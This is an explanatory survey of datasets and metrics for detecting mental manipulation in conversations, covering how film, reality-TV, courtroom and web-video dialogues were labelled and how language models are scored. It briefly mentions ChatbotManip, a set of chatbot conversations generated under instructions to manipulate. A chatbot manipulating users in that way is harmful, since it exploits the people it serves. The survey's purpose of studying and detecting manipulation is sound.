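# Datasets for detecting mental manipulation in dialogue and how language models perform on them

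## What counts as mental manipulation in a conversation, and how is a detector scored?

Mental manipulation is the use of language to influence, alter or control a person's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Philosophers have debated the concept since at least the 1970s, but computer scientists began trying to detect it in text much later. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first datasets for this task, with 4,000 short dialogues from film scripts labelled by human annotators. Other groups later released datasets of conversations from courtrooms, reality television and chatbots. In the usual test, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text, such as GPT-4) classifies a conversation as manipulative or not, and researchers compare its answer with the human label.

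One MentalManip dialogue has six short lines. The first speaker flatters the second and says they would be happy together. When the second speaker wonders how anyone could know that, the first answers, "I just know. I know you'll love it." The second speaker admits to being scared, and the first replies that there is nothing to worry about. An annotator marked the dialogue as manipulative, labeled the tactic "persuasion or seduction", and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

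Nobody in the dialogue insults or threatens anyone, and no line is plainly false. The case for the label is that the second speaker got an assurance instead of the reason they wanted, and that the first speaker dismissed the fear and stood to gain by doing so. But a sincere, clumsy admirer could say much the same words. The label depends on a guess about the speaker's intent, and six lines offer little evidence of it.

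### The working definition and its source

Wang and colleagues use the definition at the head of this section. They say it matches one of the accounts in Anne Barnhill's survey of how philosophers define manipulation, a chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). In 2014, Barnhill herself defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that typically do not serve the person's own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes this definition. A belief falls short if it is false, for instance, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation.

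The MentalManip definition and Barnhill's 2014 definition cover different cases. Read literally, the MentalManip definition includes a job applicant who truthfully describes her experience, since she uses language to change the interviewer's perception and benefits from it. Barnhill's definition excludes her because the belief she gives the interviewer is true, and therefore not defective. Barnhill also accepts that manipulation can be for the good of the person manipulated. She cites a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a son tricks his mother into going to the hospital she needs. The MentalManip definition seems to exclude the son because it requires manipulation to be "for the manipulator's benefit".

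Other definitions add conditions. Wang and colleagues also call manipulation a "deceptive strategy", and Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, use almost the same wording for their reality-television collection, MultiManip. Both papers cite Barnhill's 2014 essay there, which is slightly odd because, by her own account, the essay argues that manipulation need not be deceptive or covert. Her counterexample is the guilt trip, which can be blatant. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), a Dartmouth news article, MentalManip's lead author describes manipulation as a deliberate form of verbal abuse. Her examples are a boss who threatens to sabotage someone's career and emotional blackmail in a toxic relationship.

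Barnhill doubts that philosophers will ever agree on one account of manipulation. She says people may disagree about a particular case because they hold different theories of manipulation, or because they share a theory but disagree about something it depends on, such as how much fear a situation warrants or what the speaker intended. She advises asking which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative, rather than trying to decide whether it "really" is manipulation. Researchers who want a yes-or-no label cannot follow this advice, because they or their annotators have to decide whether each case is manipulation.

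### Insult, pressure and honest persuasion

Programs that detect "toxic" speech, meaning rude, disrespectful or offensive language, existed well before MentalManip. Toxicity and manipulation overlap, since intimidation is both. But "You're an idiot" may be meant only to hurt, while a compliment such as "Someone as clever as you hardly needs to read the contract" may be manipulative and much more dangerous. Emotional tone does not separate manipulative from non-manipulative dialogues either. Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the MentalManip dialogues for which all annotators agreed on whether manipulation was present, and joy and anger were the most common emotions in both groups.

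Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) base the distinction on how each treats the target's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They separate manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately plants a false belief. They also hold that the process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails. This matters for detection because a transcript usually shows the attempt but often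 ends before showing whether it worked.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on concealment. In its account, a manipulator pursues an undisclosed aim, whereas a persuader argues openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. This fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product, but it fits less well with nagging or peer pressure, where everyone can see what the speaker wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds difficulties with all of them. Plenty of non-rational influence is innocent, such as a graphic warning about smoking or dressing well for an interview. Gorin描 describes a man who gives a relative rational arguments against the existence of God because he expects the loss of faith to drive the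 relative to suicide, which would bring him an inheritance. Most people would call the man a manipulator, even though the relative's reasoning works as it should.

The datasets disagree about whether persuasion counts as manipulation. MentalManip lists "persuasion or seduction" as a manipulative tactic, and its definition includes using logical reasoning to make others lower their defences. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the courtroom dataset LegalCon, lists plain "persuasion" as a tactic. It defines this as influence through reasoning or an appeal to someone's interests, which is very close to what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, contains chatbot conversations generated under various instructions, and it groups "be persuasive" with "be helpful" among the instructions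 that did not call for manipulation.

### Gaslighting and guilt-tripping

Gaslighting means making a person doubt their own perception, memory or judgment. In an invented example, a speaker says, "We never agreed on that. You keep imagining conversations lately, so let me deal with the bank from now on." The denial alone might be an honest difference of memory, but the speaker then claims that the listener's memory is unreliable and uses this as a reason for the listener to hand over control.

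Guilt-tripping means making a person feel guilty so that they comply. In another invented example, a speaker says, "Go to your party, then. I'll sit here by myself, after everything I gave up for you." Everything the speaker says could be true, and the listener probably knows exactly what the speaker wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if they are planning something seriously immoral.

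Machine-learning papers also use "gaslighting" to mean pressing a model to abandon a correct answer, which is a different subject from detecting manipulation in dialogue. *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) uses the word this way, as does *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), which covers models that interpret video.

LegalCon and ChatbotManip both label gaslighting and guilt-tripping. MentalManip has no labels with those names. Its nearest equivalents are "denial", where the manipulator denies wrongdoing or feigns confusion, and "accusation", where the manipulator suggests that the victim is selfish or at fault. A gaslighting score from LegalCon or ChatbotManip therefore has no direct counterpart in MentalManip.

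### The questions put to a detector

The basic task is to decide whether a dialogue contains manipulation. The next is to identify the tactics used. There may be more than one, since a speaker can shame and threaten someone at the same time. MentalManip has labels for eleven tactics and for five vulnerabilities that the manipulator exploits in the victim: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, an excessive sense of responsibility, and "over-intellectualization", the habit of assuming that hurtful behaviour must have a justified reason. In the dialogue about being happy together, the annotator chose naivety.

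LegalCon adds the question of who the primary manipulator is. This can be hard to answer even with two speakers. Some MentalManip annotators reported dialogues in which both speakers manipulated each other, leaving no clear victim.

Scores depend on how researchers link these questions. Wang and colleagues told the models that a dialogue contained manipulation before asking them for the tactic. Sheshanarayana and colleagues asked for presence, manipulator and tactics in a single prompt, where the last two questions depended on a yes to the first. A model that wrongly answered "no" to the first question therefore missed the other two as well.

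Researchers can put such questions to a model in several ways:

- **Zero-shot prompting** gives the model the question and the dialogue and no worked examples. Wang and colleagues simply asked whether the dialogue contained elements of mental manipulation and told the model to reply only yes or no.
- **Few-shot prompting** adds a handful of solved examples. For the presence task Wang and colleagues supplied two manipulative dialogues and one non-manipulative one, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues supplied three and two.
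- **Chain-of-thought prompting** asks the model to write out its reasoning in steps before it answers. In the LegalCon experiments, for example, the model first worked through what each party's statements suggested about their motives.
- **Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on labelled examples, which changes the model itself, where prompting only changes what it reads. The researchers keep some labelled dialogues out of the training and test on those.

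### Scoring the answers

Suppose a collection holds 100 dialogues, 70 of them labelled manipulative, and a detector gives these invented results:

| | Detector: "manipulative" | Detector: "not manipulative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulative | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Labelled non-manipulative | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Every measure in the next table is calculated from those four counts. The last column gives the scores of a detector that always answers "manipulative".

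| Measure | Meaning | This detector | Always "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of "manipulative" verdicts that match the label | 56/68 = 82% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Recall | Share of labelled manipulative dialogues that the detector finds | 56/70 = 80% | 70/70 = 100% |
| Miss rate | Share of labelled manipulative dialogues that it passes over (1 minus recall) | 14/70 = 20% | 0/70 = 0% |
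| False positive rate | Share of non-manipulative dialogues that it calls manipulative | 12/30 = 40% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the label | 74/100 = 74% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 scores of the two classes | 0.70 | 0.41 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Here, F1 is 0.81 for the manipulative class. For the non-manipulative class, precision is 18/32 and recall is 18/30, so F1 is 0.58. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one.

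The always-yes detector is useless, but its accuracy is only four points lower than the other detector's, and its F1 on the manipulative class is slightly higher, at 0.82 against 0.81. Its failure is visible in its false positive rate of 100%. It also shows in macro F1, because the detector never identifies a non-manipulative dialogue and so scores zero on that class.

The mix of 70 and 30 is close to the real one in MentalManip, where annotators labelled 2,016 of the 2,915 dialogues in the consensus subset manipulative, or 69%. In a zero-shot test on 583 of these dialogues, Llama-2-13B, a fairly small model from Meta, behaved much like the always-yes detector, calling 574 of them manipulative. Its accuracy was 69.6%, only 1.2 points higher than it would have scored by answering "yes" every time (68.4%).

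Precision also depends on how common manipulation is in the test set. Suppose the invented detector, with the same miss rate and false positive rate, were run on 100 dialogues of which only 5 were manipulative. It would find 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag 38 of the other 95, so fewer than one in ten of the dialogues it flagged would be manipulative. Wang and colleagues note that manipulative language is fairly sparse in conversation, so this second case is probably closer to ordinary life. All of these measures also treat the human label as correct. Where annotators disagree, a "false positive" may be a defensible reading that was outvoted.

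Tactics are a little harder to score because the right answer can include several of them. For example, a conversation might be labeled with guilt-tripping and evasion, while a model predicts guilt-tripping and gaslighting. If accuracy requires the whole set to match, the model scores zero. The Jaccard coefficient, which Sheshanarayana and colleagues report, gives partial credit by dividing the number of tactics in both sets by the number in either, which here is one out of three. Some papers also report micro F1, which pools the counts from all tactics into one score, so common tactics affect it most.

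A column headed "F1" can contain any of several averages. In the LegalCon results for detecting the presence of manipulation, one model has an F1 of 0.664 with few-shot prompting. That figure is consistent with the reported precision, recall and accuracy if the F1 is weighted by class size, while the macro F1 from the same counts would be about 0.65. The gap widens as a model gets closer to labelling every dialogue manipulative. With zero-shot prompting, the same model has a reported F1 of 0.518, and its macro F1 would be about 0.45.

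## How were the collections of human conversations made and labelled?

In *Crowdsourced Detection of Emotionally Manipulative Language* (2020), Huffaker, Kummerfeld and colleagues used crowd workers to identify emotionally manipulative language, four years before MentalManip appeared. For MentalManip, Wang and colleagues wanted whole exchanges between people, because a single post or comment loses the context that often makes a line manipulative. They also preferred human-written text to text from a language model. The Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus met both conditions. It contains 220,579 conversational exchanges, nearly all between two characters, from 617 film scripts in many genres. Wang and colleagues used only two-person dialogues and renamed the speakers "Person1" and "Person2" so that names would not bias judgments.

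### Searching film scripts for manipulation

Most film dialogue is not manipulative, so Wang and colleagues used a list of stock phrases and a pair of language models to narrow the corpus down before people labelled it.

To make the list, they searched Google for "phrases manipulative people use" and similar queries, and copied phrases from advice websites. They put the phrases into the present tense, shortened them and merged those with similar meanings. For example, "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway" became "nobody cares about me". The finished list has 175 phrases, including "know your place", "you are too sensitive", "I do not remember" and "you would do it if you love me".

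A dialogue matched if any one of its sentences contained enough of the words in a phrase. The threshold was 100% for phrases of up to four words and 90% for five or six, which also meant every word after rounding up. It was 80% for seven to ten words and 70% for longer phrases, so a sentence with six of the seven words in "how could you do this to me" would match. This search produced 1,406 dialogues. Some of them must have been harmless, because people also say "watch your step" to warn someone on a staircase, and most people who say they do not remember something are telling the truth.

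The other search began with GPT-4 Turbo, which Wang and colleagues ran over the whole corpus with a zero-shot prompt to flag manipulative dialogues. They read 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative. They then used all 1,378, labelled with their own verdicts, to train a classifier to separate manipulation from general nastiness. The classifier was built on BERT, a small Google language model often adapted to classify text. They ran it over everything GPT-4 had flagged, and it picked out 3,739 dialogues as probably manipulative.

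After removing duplicates and dialogues that were too short or incoherent, they had 4,876 candidates, at least 70% of which had been selected using GPT-4 and BERT. They reworded some dialogues to make them easier to read and toned down profanity to spare the annotators.

This procedure probably left out manipulation too subtle for either selection method, since a manipulative dialogue could enter MentalManip only if GPT-4 flagged it or it contained a stock phrase. The non-manipulative dialogues are also not a random sample of film dialogue. Each had either matched a phrase list or been flagged as manipulative by two models, which affects how the test results should be interpreted.

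### Seventeen students and four questions

Wang and colleagues recruited 17 college students who were native or fluent speakers of English, 14 of them women. They favoured applicants who had studied psychology or linguistics, gave them tutorials and written instructions, and monitored their work. Three students read each dialogue, and Wang and colleagues varied the pairings so that the same two people did not keep judging the same dialogues. Each student answered up to four questions:

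1. Does this dialogue contain elements of mental manipulation?
2. If so, which techniques does the manipulator use? (At most three.)
3. Does the manipulation have a victim?
4. If so, which of the victim's vulnerabilities does the manipulator target? (At most two.)

The questions about techniques and vulnerabilities also had a "cannot decide" option. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and could highlight the lines they found manipulative.

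Some of the students recognised the films. Wang and colleagues mention *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, whose title character is an impostor. A student who knows the plot has evidence about his motives that a model reading only six lines lacks. The students also reported that long sessions tired them and made them oversensitive, so they saw manipulation in more and more dialogues. With three readings of each candidate dialogue, the average student had about 800 to read.

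The students produced more than 13,000 annotations. A quality review then reduced the 4,876 candidates to 4,000 dialogues, from which Wang and colleagues made two versions of the dataset. The majority version contains all 4,000 and gives each the presence label chosen by at least two of its three annotators, which makes 2,818 manipulative and 1,182 not. The consensus subset keeps only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. Annotators split two to one on the other 1,085, and the majority labelled 802 of those manipulative.

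### The tactics and vulnerabilities in MentalManip

The list of tactics draws heavily on *In Sheep's Clothing*, a popular book by George Simon about recognising and dealing with manipulative people. Wang and colleagues adjusted the list after advice from a psychological expert and comments from the annotators.

| Tactic | What the manipulator does |
|---|---|
| Denial | Denies wrongdoing, or pretends to be confused by the other person's concern |
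| Evasion | Ignores the matter, or answers vaguely or beside the point |
| Feigning innocence | Suggests that any harm was an accident |
| Rationalization | Makes excuses for inappropriate behaviour |
| Playing the victim role | Poses as the injured party to win sympathy or distract from misconduct |
| Playing the servant role | Passes off a selfish motive as service to a nobler cause |
| Shaming or belittlement | Uses sarcasm, criticism and put-downs to make someone feel inferior or embarrassed |
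| Intimidation | Puts someone on the defensive with veiled threats |
| Brandishing anger | Makes a show of anger to shock someone into giving in |
| Accusation | Suggests that the victim is at fault, selfish, uncaring or has life too easy |
| Persuasion or seduction | Uses charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to lower someone's defences |

The "persuasion or seduction" label covers logical reasoning, so an annotator who had answered yes to the first question could apply it even to an honest argument. Gaslighting has no category of its own, although several of the stock phrases, such as "you are too sensitive" and "you should not feel that way", are textbook examples of it.

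The five vulnerabilities describe the victim:

- **Naivety:** trusts people easily and finds it hard to accept that they might mean harm.
- **Dependency:** relies on the manipulator emotionally or for some practical benefit.
- **Over-responsibility:** is very self-critical and takes the blame for things the manipulator did.
- **Over-intellectualization:** assumes that hurtful behaviour must have a good reason.
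- **Low self-esteem:** doubts themselves and lacks the confidence to pursue what they want.

A tactic or vulnerability became part of the final label if at least two annotators had chosen it for the same dialogue. Annotators could agree that a dialogue was manipulative but each name a different tactic, which left it without a tactic label. In the consensus subset, 268 of the 2,016 manipulative dialogues (13%) had no tactic label, as did 664 of 2,818 (24%) in the majority version.

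The difference comes from the dialogues with a split vote. The annotator who answered "no" to the first question never reached the one about tactics, so a tactic label required the other two to agree. Of the 802 manipulative dialogues with a two-to-one vote, 396 (nearly half) have no tactic label.

Vulnerability labels are even scarcer. Only 605 of the 2,016 manipulative dialogues in the consensus subset have one, perhaps because a trait like low self-esteem is harder to detect in a few lines of film dialogue than a threat is.

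### Reality television and courtrooms

Khanna and colleagues objected that films follow familiar tropes and that MentalManip contains only two-person conversations. For MultiManip, they used transcripts of several seasons of *Survivor*, an American reality show in which contestants compete in a remote place and vote one another out until one wins. The transcripts came from Fandom, a site where fans write about television and games. The contestants improvise, but the game rewards them for misleading one another, and Khanna and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to less structured conversation.

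They cut the transcripts into chunks of 10,000 characters, with an overlap of 2,000 so that a conversation at the edge of a chunk kept its context. They gave the chunks to Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, with a prompt that contained the name and definition of one tactic and an instruction to extract conversations that used it. Each conversation had to have three participants who all spoke more than once. They used a separate prompt to extract conversations free of manipulation.

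The negative examples in MultiManip therefore differ from those in MentalManip. Most non-manipulative dialogues in MentalManip are ones that GPT-4 and BERT had wrongly classified as manipulative, while most in MultiManip began as passages that a model had selected as non-manipulative. This should make the two classes easier to tell apart in MultiManip. The model also wrote out each conversation in a fixed format. Khanna and colleagues describe removing irrelevant parts by hand, but they do not mention checking the wording against the transcript.

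Five undergraduates, two women and three men, labelled the resulting dialogues after training with worked examples and a reference manual. Khanna and colleagues advised them to label no more than 20 dialogues a day, a sensible precaution given that the MentalManip annotators had reported fatigue. All five read every dialogue and decided whether it contained mental manipulation and, if so, which tactics. The tactics are the eleven from MentalManip, with nearly identical definitions.

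The final label was the most common answer, with "non-manipulative" counted as a twelfth option alongside the tactics. If several answers tied, the dialogue received all of them. This is looser than requiring a majority, since a tactic could win with two votes out of five, and the average for accusation was 1.8. Read literally, the rule also allows a dialogue to count as non-manipulative when most annotators saw manipulation, for example if two saw none and the other three each named a different tactic.

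In one MultiManip conversation from *Survivor*, a contestant says their credo is to "love many, trust few, do wrong to none". When another contestant asks how they decide whom to trust, the first says it depends on whether the other person's strategy fits with their own. The annotators remarked that this technically met the definition of rationalization but sounded sincere. The answer may also accurately describe how contestants have to play the game.

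Khanna and colleagues say MultiManip has 220 dialogues, but their breakdown adds up to 213, with 105 non-manipulative dialogues and 9 to 12 for each tactic. By either count, about half are manipulative. They say this balance mirrors real conversation, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that manipulative language is relatively rare there. An even split is useful for testing, but it is not an estimate of how often people manipulate each other.

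Sheshanarayana and colleagues took the courtroom dialogues in LegalCon partly from Oyez, an archive of the United States Supreme Court, and partly from the television programmes *Paternity Court*, *Support Court with Judge Vonda B.* and *The People's Court*. They describe the programmes as staged but point out that judges and legal professionals appear in them. They do not say how many dialogues came from each source. Supreme Court arguments are very different from televised disputes about paternity, so it would be useful to know whether the manipulative dialogues come mainly from television.

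Sheshanarayana and colleagues selected passages for length, rather than searching for stock phrases or having a model choose them. Most of the dialogues are about 1,000 words long. They replaced names with the roles of plaintiff, defendant, lawyer for either side, and judge. In one manipulative dialogue, two parents argue about the cost of their daughter's birthday party, and one tells the judge that the spending has become frivolous.

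The labelling scheme asks whether the dialogue is manipulative, who the primary manipulator is, and which tactics that person uses. Sheshanarayana and colleagues reviewed legal and psychological studies to draw up their own list of eleven tactics, which they then refined with psychology professors:

| Tactic | LegalCon definition, in short |
|---|---|
| Gaslighting | Denying the truth or altering reality so that someone doubts their perceptions or sanity |
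| Guilt-tripping | Making someone feel guilty in order to control what they do |
| Persuasion | Influencing someone through reasoning or an appeal to their interests |
| Evasion | Avoiding a question or a responsibility |
| Framing the narrative | Highlighting selected parts of a story to shape how an audience understands it |
| Dismissal | Ignoring concerns or questions in order to control information and other people's choices |
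| Character attack | Making a deliberate, sustained effort to damage someone's reputation |
| Deflection | Shifting attention or blame onto someone or something else |
| Minimization | Playing down events, feelings or experiences |
| Emotional appeal | Working on fear, guilt or sympathy instead of offering evidence |
| Playing the victim | Exaggerating or inventing an injury |

Several of these overlap. A speaker who makes the other side feel guilty is both guilt-tripping and making an emotional appeal, and someone who answers a question by blaming another person is both evading and deflecting. The list also covers much ordinary advocacy. A lawyer who opens with the facts that help the client is "framing the narrative", and one who argues well is using "persuasion". Everyone in court knows that each side is presenting its own case, and the judge hears both. The annotators had to decide for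 themselves whether that makes such framing less manipulative.

Those annotators were the four authors. They labelled the dialogues by hand after language models gave inadequate results, though they still drew on "evidences and inferences" from the models. They tried to keep only dialogues on which a majority of them agreed. They also designed the detection method that they tested on LegalCon, so their idea of manipulation shaped both the method and the labels, which made the test less independent than it would have been with outside annotators.

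Sheshanarayana and colleagues count 1,063 dialogues in LegalCon, 663 of them manipulative (62%). Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report 1,038 in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*. This does not appear to be a typo, because they set aside a fifth of LegalCon for testing and their test set has 208 dialogues, a fifth of 1,038. The version they used seems to be missing 25 dialogues, too few to change any conclusion.

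### Conversations from web videos

Gao and colleagues built the ReaMent collection because they thought that film scripts and court transcripts represented everyday manipulation poorly. They started from YTD-18M, a corpus of over 18 million short dialogues reconstructed from the automatic transcripts of web videos, including interviews, group discussions, instruction and outdoor activities. They drew 102,000 dialogues at random and replaced all names with "Person1" and "Person2".

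To find likely cases of manipulation, Gao and colleagues used the 175 stock phrases from MentalManip, with the same matching thresholds, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They then added a random selection of the dialogues that neither method had flagged. This improves on MentalManip because the random additions can include ordinary conversations and manipulation that both methods missed. Gao and colleagues do not say how many of the resulting 9,401 candidates were added at random.

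Gao and colleagues recruited undergraduate and graduate students who were native or fluent speakers of English to label ReaMent. After training, each applicant labelled 100 dialogues from MentalManip's consensus subset, and only the twelve who matched at least 85% of the existing labels could continue. This test keeps out careless applicants, since someone who answered "manipulative" every time would score about 69% on a typical sample. But it would also exclude a careful applicant who disagreed with the existing labels often enough, for example by not counting flattery or plain threats as mental manipulation. ReaMent's labels therefore partly reflect the judgment of the 17 students who labelled MentalManip, and are not a fully independent opinion on what manipulation is.

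Gao and colleagues divided the twelve annotators into four groups of three, and each group labelled a different share of the dialogues. If the shares were equal, each annotator read about 2,350 dialogues, nearly three times as many as the average MentalManip annotator. Their task was simpler, however, as they only had to judge whether each dialogue was manipulative, using MentalManip's definition, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They were not asked about tactics, victims or vulnerabilities, so ReaMent can be used to test whether a model detects manipulation but not whether it recognises a specific tactic, such as guilt-tripping.

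After labelling, Gao and colleagues removed labels they considered low-quality, which cut ReaMent from 9,401 dialogues to 5,000, a loss of 47%. MentalManip lost 18% of its candidates at the same stage. Of the 5,000 dialogues left in ReaMent, 3,417 (68%) are manipulative. All three annotators agreed on 3,355 of the 5,000, and 70% of this consensus subset is manipulative.

The dialogues are about four turns and 80 words long. They contain the hesitations and unfinished sentences of real speech, as well as automatic transcription errors. In one dialogue, which annotators labelled non-manipulative, Person1 asks whether this would be a good time to come over. Two turns later, Person1 needs a couple of minutes to "spruce up", and Person2 promises to explain on arrival. The transcript apparently swaps the speakers halfway through. In a manipulative dialogue, this kind of error could reverse who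 appears to be pressuring whom.

### Polish teenagers, abusive messages and stories of gaslighting

These four collections are all in English. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents one in Polish, with a machine translation into English. Its 1,021 texts cover attempts to influence teenagers. Of these, 621 are dialogues, and the rest are single utterances and short narratives.

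Szczęsny and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write their dialogues. They first drew up 330 combinations of topic, relationship, setting, goal, technique and outcome, leaving out unlikely ones such as a parent and child talking in a live video chat. The model wrote three texts for each combination, plus 40 texts meant to contain no social influence. Annotators then corrected whatever did not sound like young people, changing 563 texts.

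The labelling is more elaborate than in any of the English collections. Szczęsny and colleagues recruited five teenagers (aged 18 or 19, since the study did not involve minors), five parents, five teachers, five psychologists and five communication experts, and aimed to have one person from each group read every text. Annotators rated how clearly influence was present on a five-point scale, rather than answering yes or no. They chose from 20 techniques, including guilt, flattery, showing disappointment and "the power of word 'love'", and also described the speaker's intention and the possible consequences. At the end they relabelled their first 30 texts, which makes it possible to check whether their standards had drifted. This check would also have been useful in MentalManip, given what its annotators said about becoming oversensitive.

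In one text, a mother criticises her son Kuba for wearing ripped jeans to school. She compares him with a well-dressed classmate and warns that nobody will take him seriously later. A teenage annotator and a communication expert both found the influence clearly visible and chose anticipatory regret and an appeal to "how we do it here". The teenager also saw fear and anxiety, and rated the possible consequences as significant, while the expert rated them as moderate. The expert added that Kuba also used a technique when he argued that everyone wears such jeans.

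This is social influence, but it is less clearly mental manipulation, since the mother may well believe she is acting for her son's good. *IMPACTeen* does not ask its annotators to decide whether it is manipulation. A technique counts as present if at least three of the five annotators chose it, and a psychologist settled the 84 texts where no technique reached that number. The final labels show at least one technique in 957 texts (94%), a figure that is not comparable with the shares of manipulative dialogues in the other collections. The other 64 texts were labelled as containing none. DeepSeek-V3 wrote only 40 texts that were meant to contain no technique, so at least 24 of the 64 were meant to show influence.

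Other recent collections cover related abuse but don't contain conversations. The Gender and Tech Research Lab's *Expert-Annotated Reddit Posts on Six Classes of Psychological Abuse* contains posts from 2021 in three forums about abusive relationships, domestic violence and emotional abuse. Four experts labelled each post, and a post can belong to several classes. *SecondLook* (2025), from New College of Florida, is a set of text messages for training programs to flag abuse between people who are dating, and the eventual aim is a phone app. Forum posts can include history that a short dialogue lacks, such as how often something has happened, but they usually give one person's account. Text messages record the abuser's own words, but without the rest of the exchange, a reader may not know what the abuser was replying to.

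*How to Build a Gaslighting Detector* deals specifically with gaslighting between people. The researchers asked 1,034 young adults to write definitions of gaslighting and stories about it. They measured the emotional content of the words on 22 dimensions and combined these into a typical profile of gaslighting. They then score a new text by how closely its own profile matches the typical one. They tested this on 619 stories that they had held back, which they compared with explanatory text from Wikipedia. This is an easy test, because a personal story about being deceived differs from an encyclopedia article in much more than gaslighting. Comparing stories of gaslighting with stories of ordinary quarrels would be harder. The method is also based on how people describe gaslighting after they have recognised it. The words of someone doing it may carry quite different emotions, such as the affection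 in "You're tired, love, you must have dreamt it".

### The collections compared

The shares in the last column depend on how researchers searched for dialogues and which ones they threw away, so the shares don't measure how common manipulation is in films, courtrooms or web videos.

| Collection | Source | Size | Speakers | Labels | Share manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, majority version | Film scripts | 4,000 dialogues | 2 | Presence, 11 tactics, victim, 5 vulnerabilities | 70% |
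| MentalManip, consensus subset | Film scripts | 2,915 dialogues | 2 | As above | 69% |
| MultiManip | Transcripts of *Survivor* | 220 dialogues | 3 | Presence, the same 11 tactics | About half |
| LegalCon | US courts and staged court programmes | 1,063 dialogues (1,038 in a later count) | Plaintiff, defendant, lawyers, judge | Presence, primary manipulator, 11 tactics of its own | 62% |
| ReaMent, full version | Web videos | 5,000 dialogues | 2 | Presence | 68% |
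| ReaMent, consensus subset | Web videos | 3,355 dialogues | 2 | Presence | 70% |
| IMPACTeen | Texts by DeepSeek-V3, edited by people | 1,021 texts, 621 of them dialogues | Varies | Strength of influence, 20 techniques, intention, consequences and others | No such label; 94% contain social influence |

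## How far do annotators agree on what is manipulative?

Three students read each dialogue in MentalManip, and all three gave the same answer about whether it contained manipulation in 2,915 of 4,000 cases, or 73%. Some of that agreement is luck. Three people who never looked at the dialogues and said "yes" at random two times out of three would still all agree on a third of them. Researchers therefore report agreement coefficients, which correct for chance:

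coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement coefficients divide the annotators' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. The coefficients used in this field differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

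### Rebuilding MentalManip's figure

Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 for the yes-or-no question. Fleiss' kappa measures how often pairs of annotators agree, and it works with any fixed number of annotators. The published counts are enough to reproduce the reported value.

The three annotators of each dialogue form three pairs. All three pairs agree in the 2,915 unanimous dialogues, and one of the three agrees in the other 1,085, where the vote was two to one. Observed agreement, the share of pairs that agree, is therefore (2,915 + 1,085/3) / 4,000, or 0.819.

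The agreement expected by chance depends on how often annotators voted "yes". Three annotators voted "yes" on 2,016 dialogues, two on 802 and one on 283, which makes 7,935 "yes" votes out of 12,000, or 66.1%. Two votes drawn at random would both be "yes" with probability 0.661² and both "no" with probability 0.339², so they would match 55.2% of the time.

Kappa is then (0.819 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.596, as reported. Since the counts for the final 4,000 dialogues give the published figure, it measures agreement on the dialogues kept after the quality review, not on all 4,876 candidates that the students read. If disagreement was one of the reasons for dropping a dialogue, the students' agreement on the full set was lower than 0.596.

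By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement. The annotators were not unanimous on 27% of the dialogues, and any two of them disagreed on 18%. At least one annotator disagreed with the label on 28% of the dialogues labelled manipulative and 24% of those labelled non-manipulative.

The same calculation applies to ReaMent, the collection of dialogues from web videos. Its annotators were unanimous on 3,355 of 5,000 dialogues and split on the other 33%. Observed agreement is 0.781 and expected agreement is 0.546, which gives a kappa of 0.516, rounded to 0.52 by Gao and colleagues. Here the annotators agreed less often on dialogues labelled non-manipulative than on those labelled manipulative. In 590 of the 1,583 non-manipulative dialogues (37%), one of the three annotators saw manipulation.

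ReaMent's lower agreement than MentalManip's is a little surprising, because its annotators had passed an entry test and Gao and colleagues discarded nearly half of the labelled dialogues as low-quality. Its material is probably harder to label. Screenwriters usually want the audience to notice a manipulator, whereas people in web videos have no such aim, and the automatic transcripts contain mistakes.

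### The other collections

| Collection | Annotators | Dialogues | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | 3 per dialogue | 4,000 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.596 |
| ReaMent | 3 per dialogue | 5,000 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| LegalCon | The 4 authors | 100 | Cohen's kappa | 0.68 |
| ChatbotManip | 3 per conversation | 100 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 |
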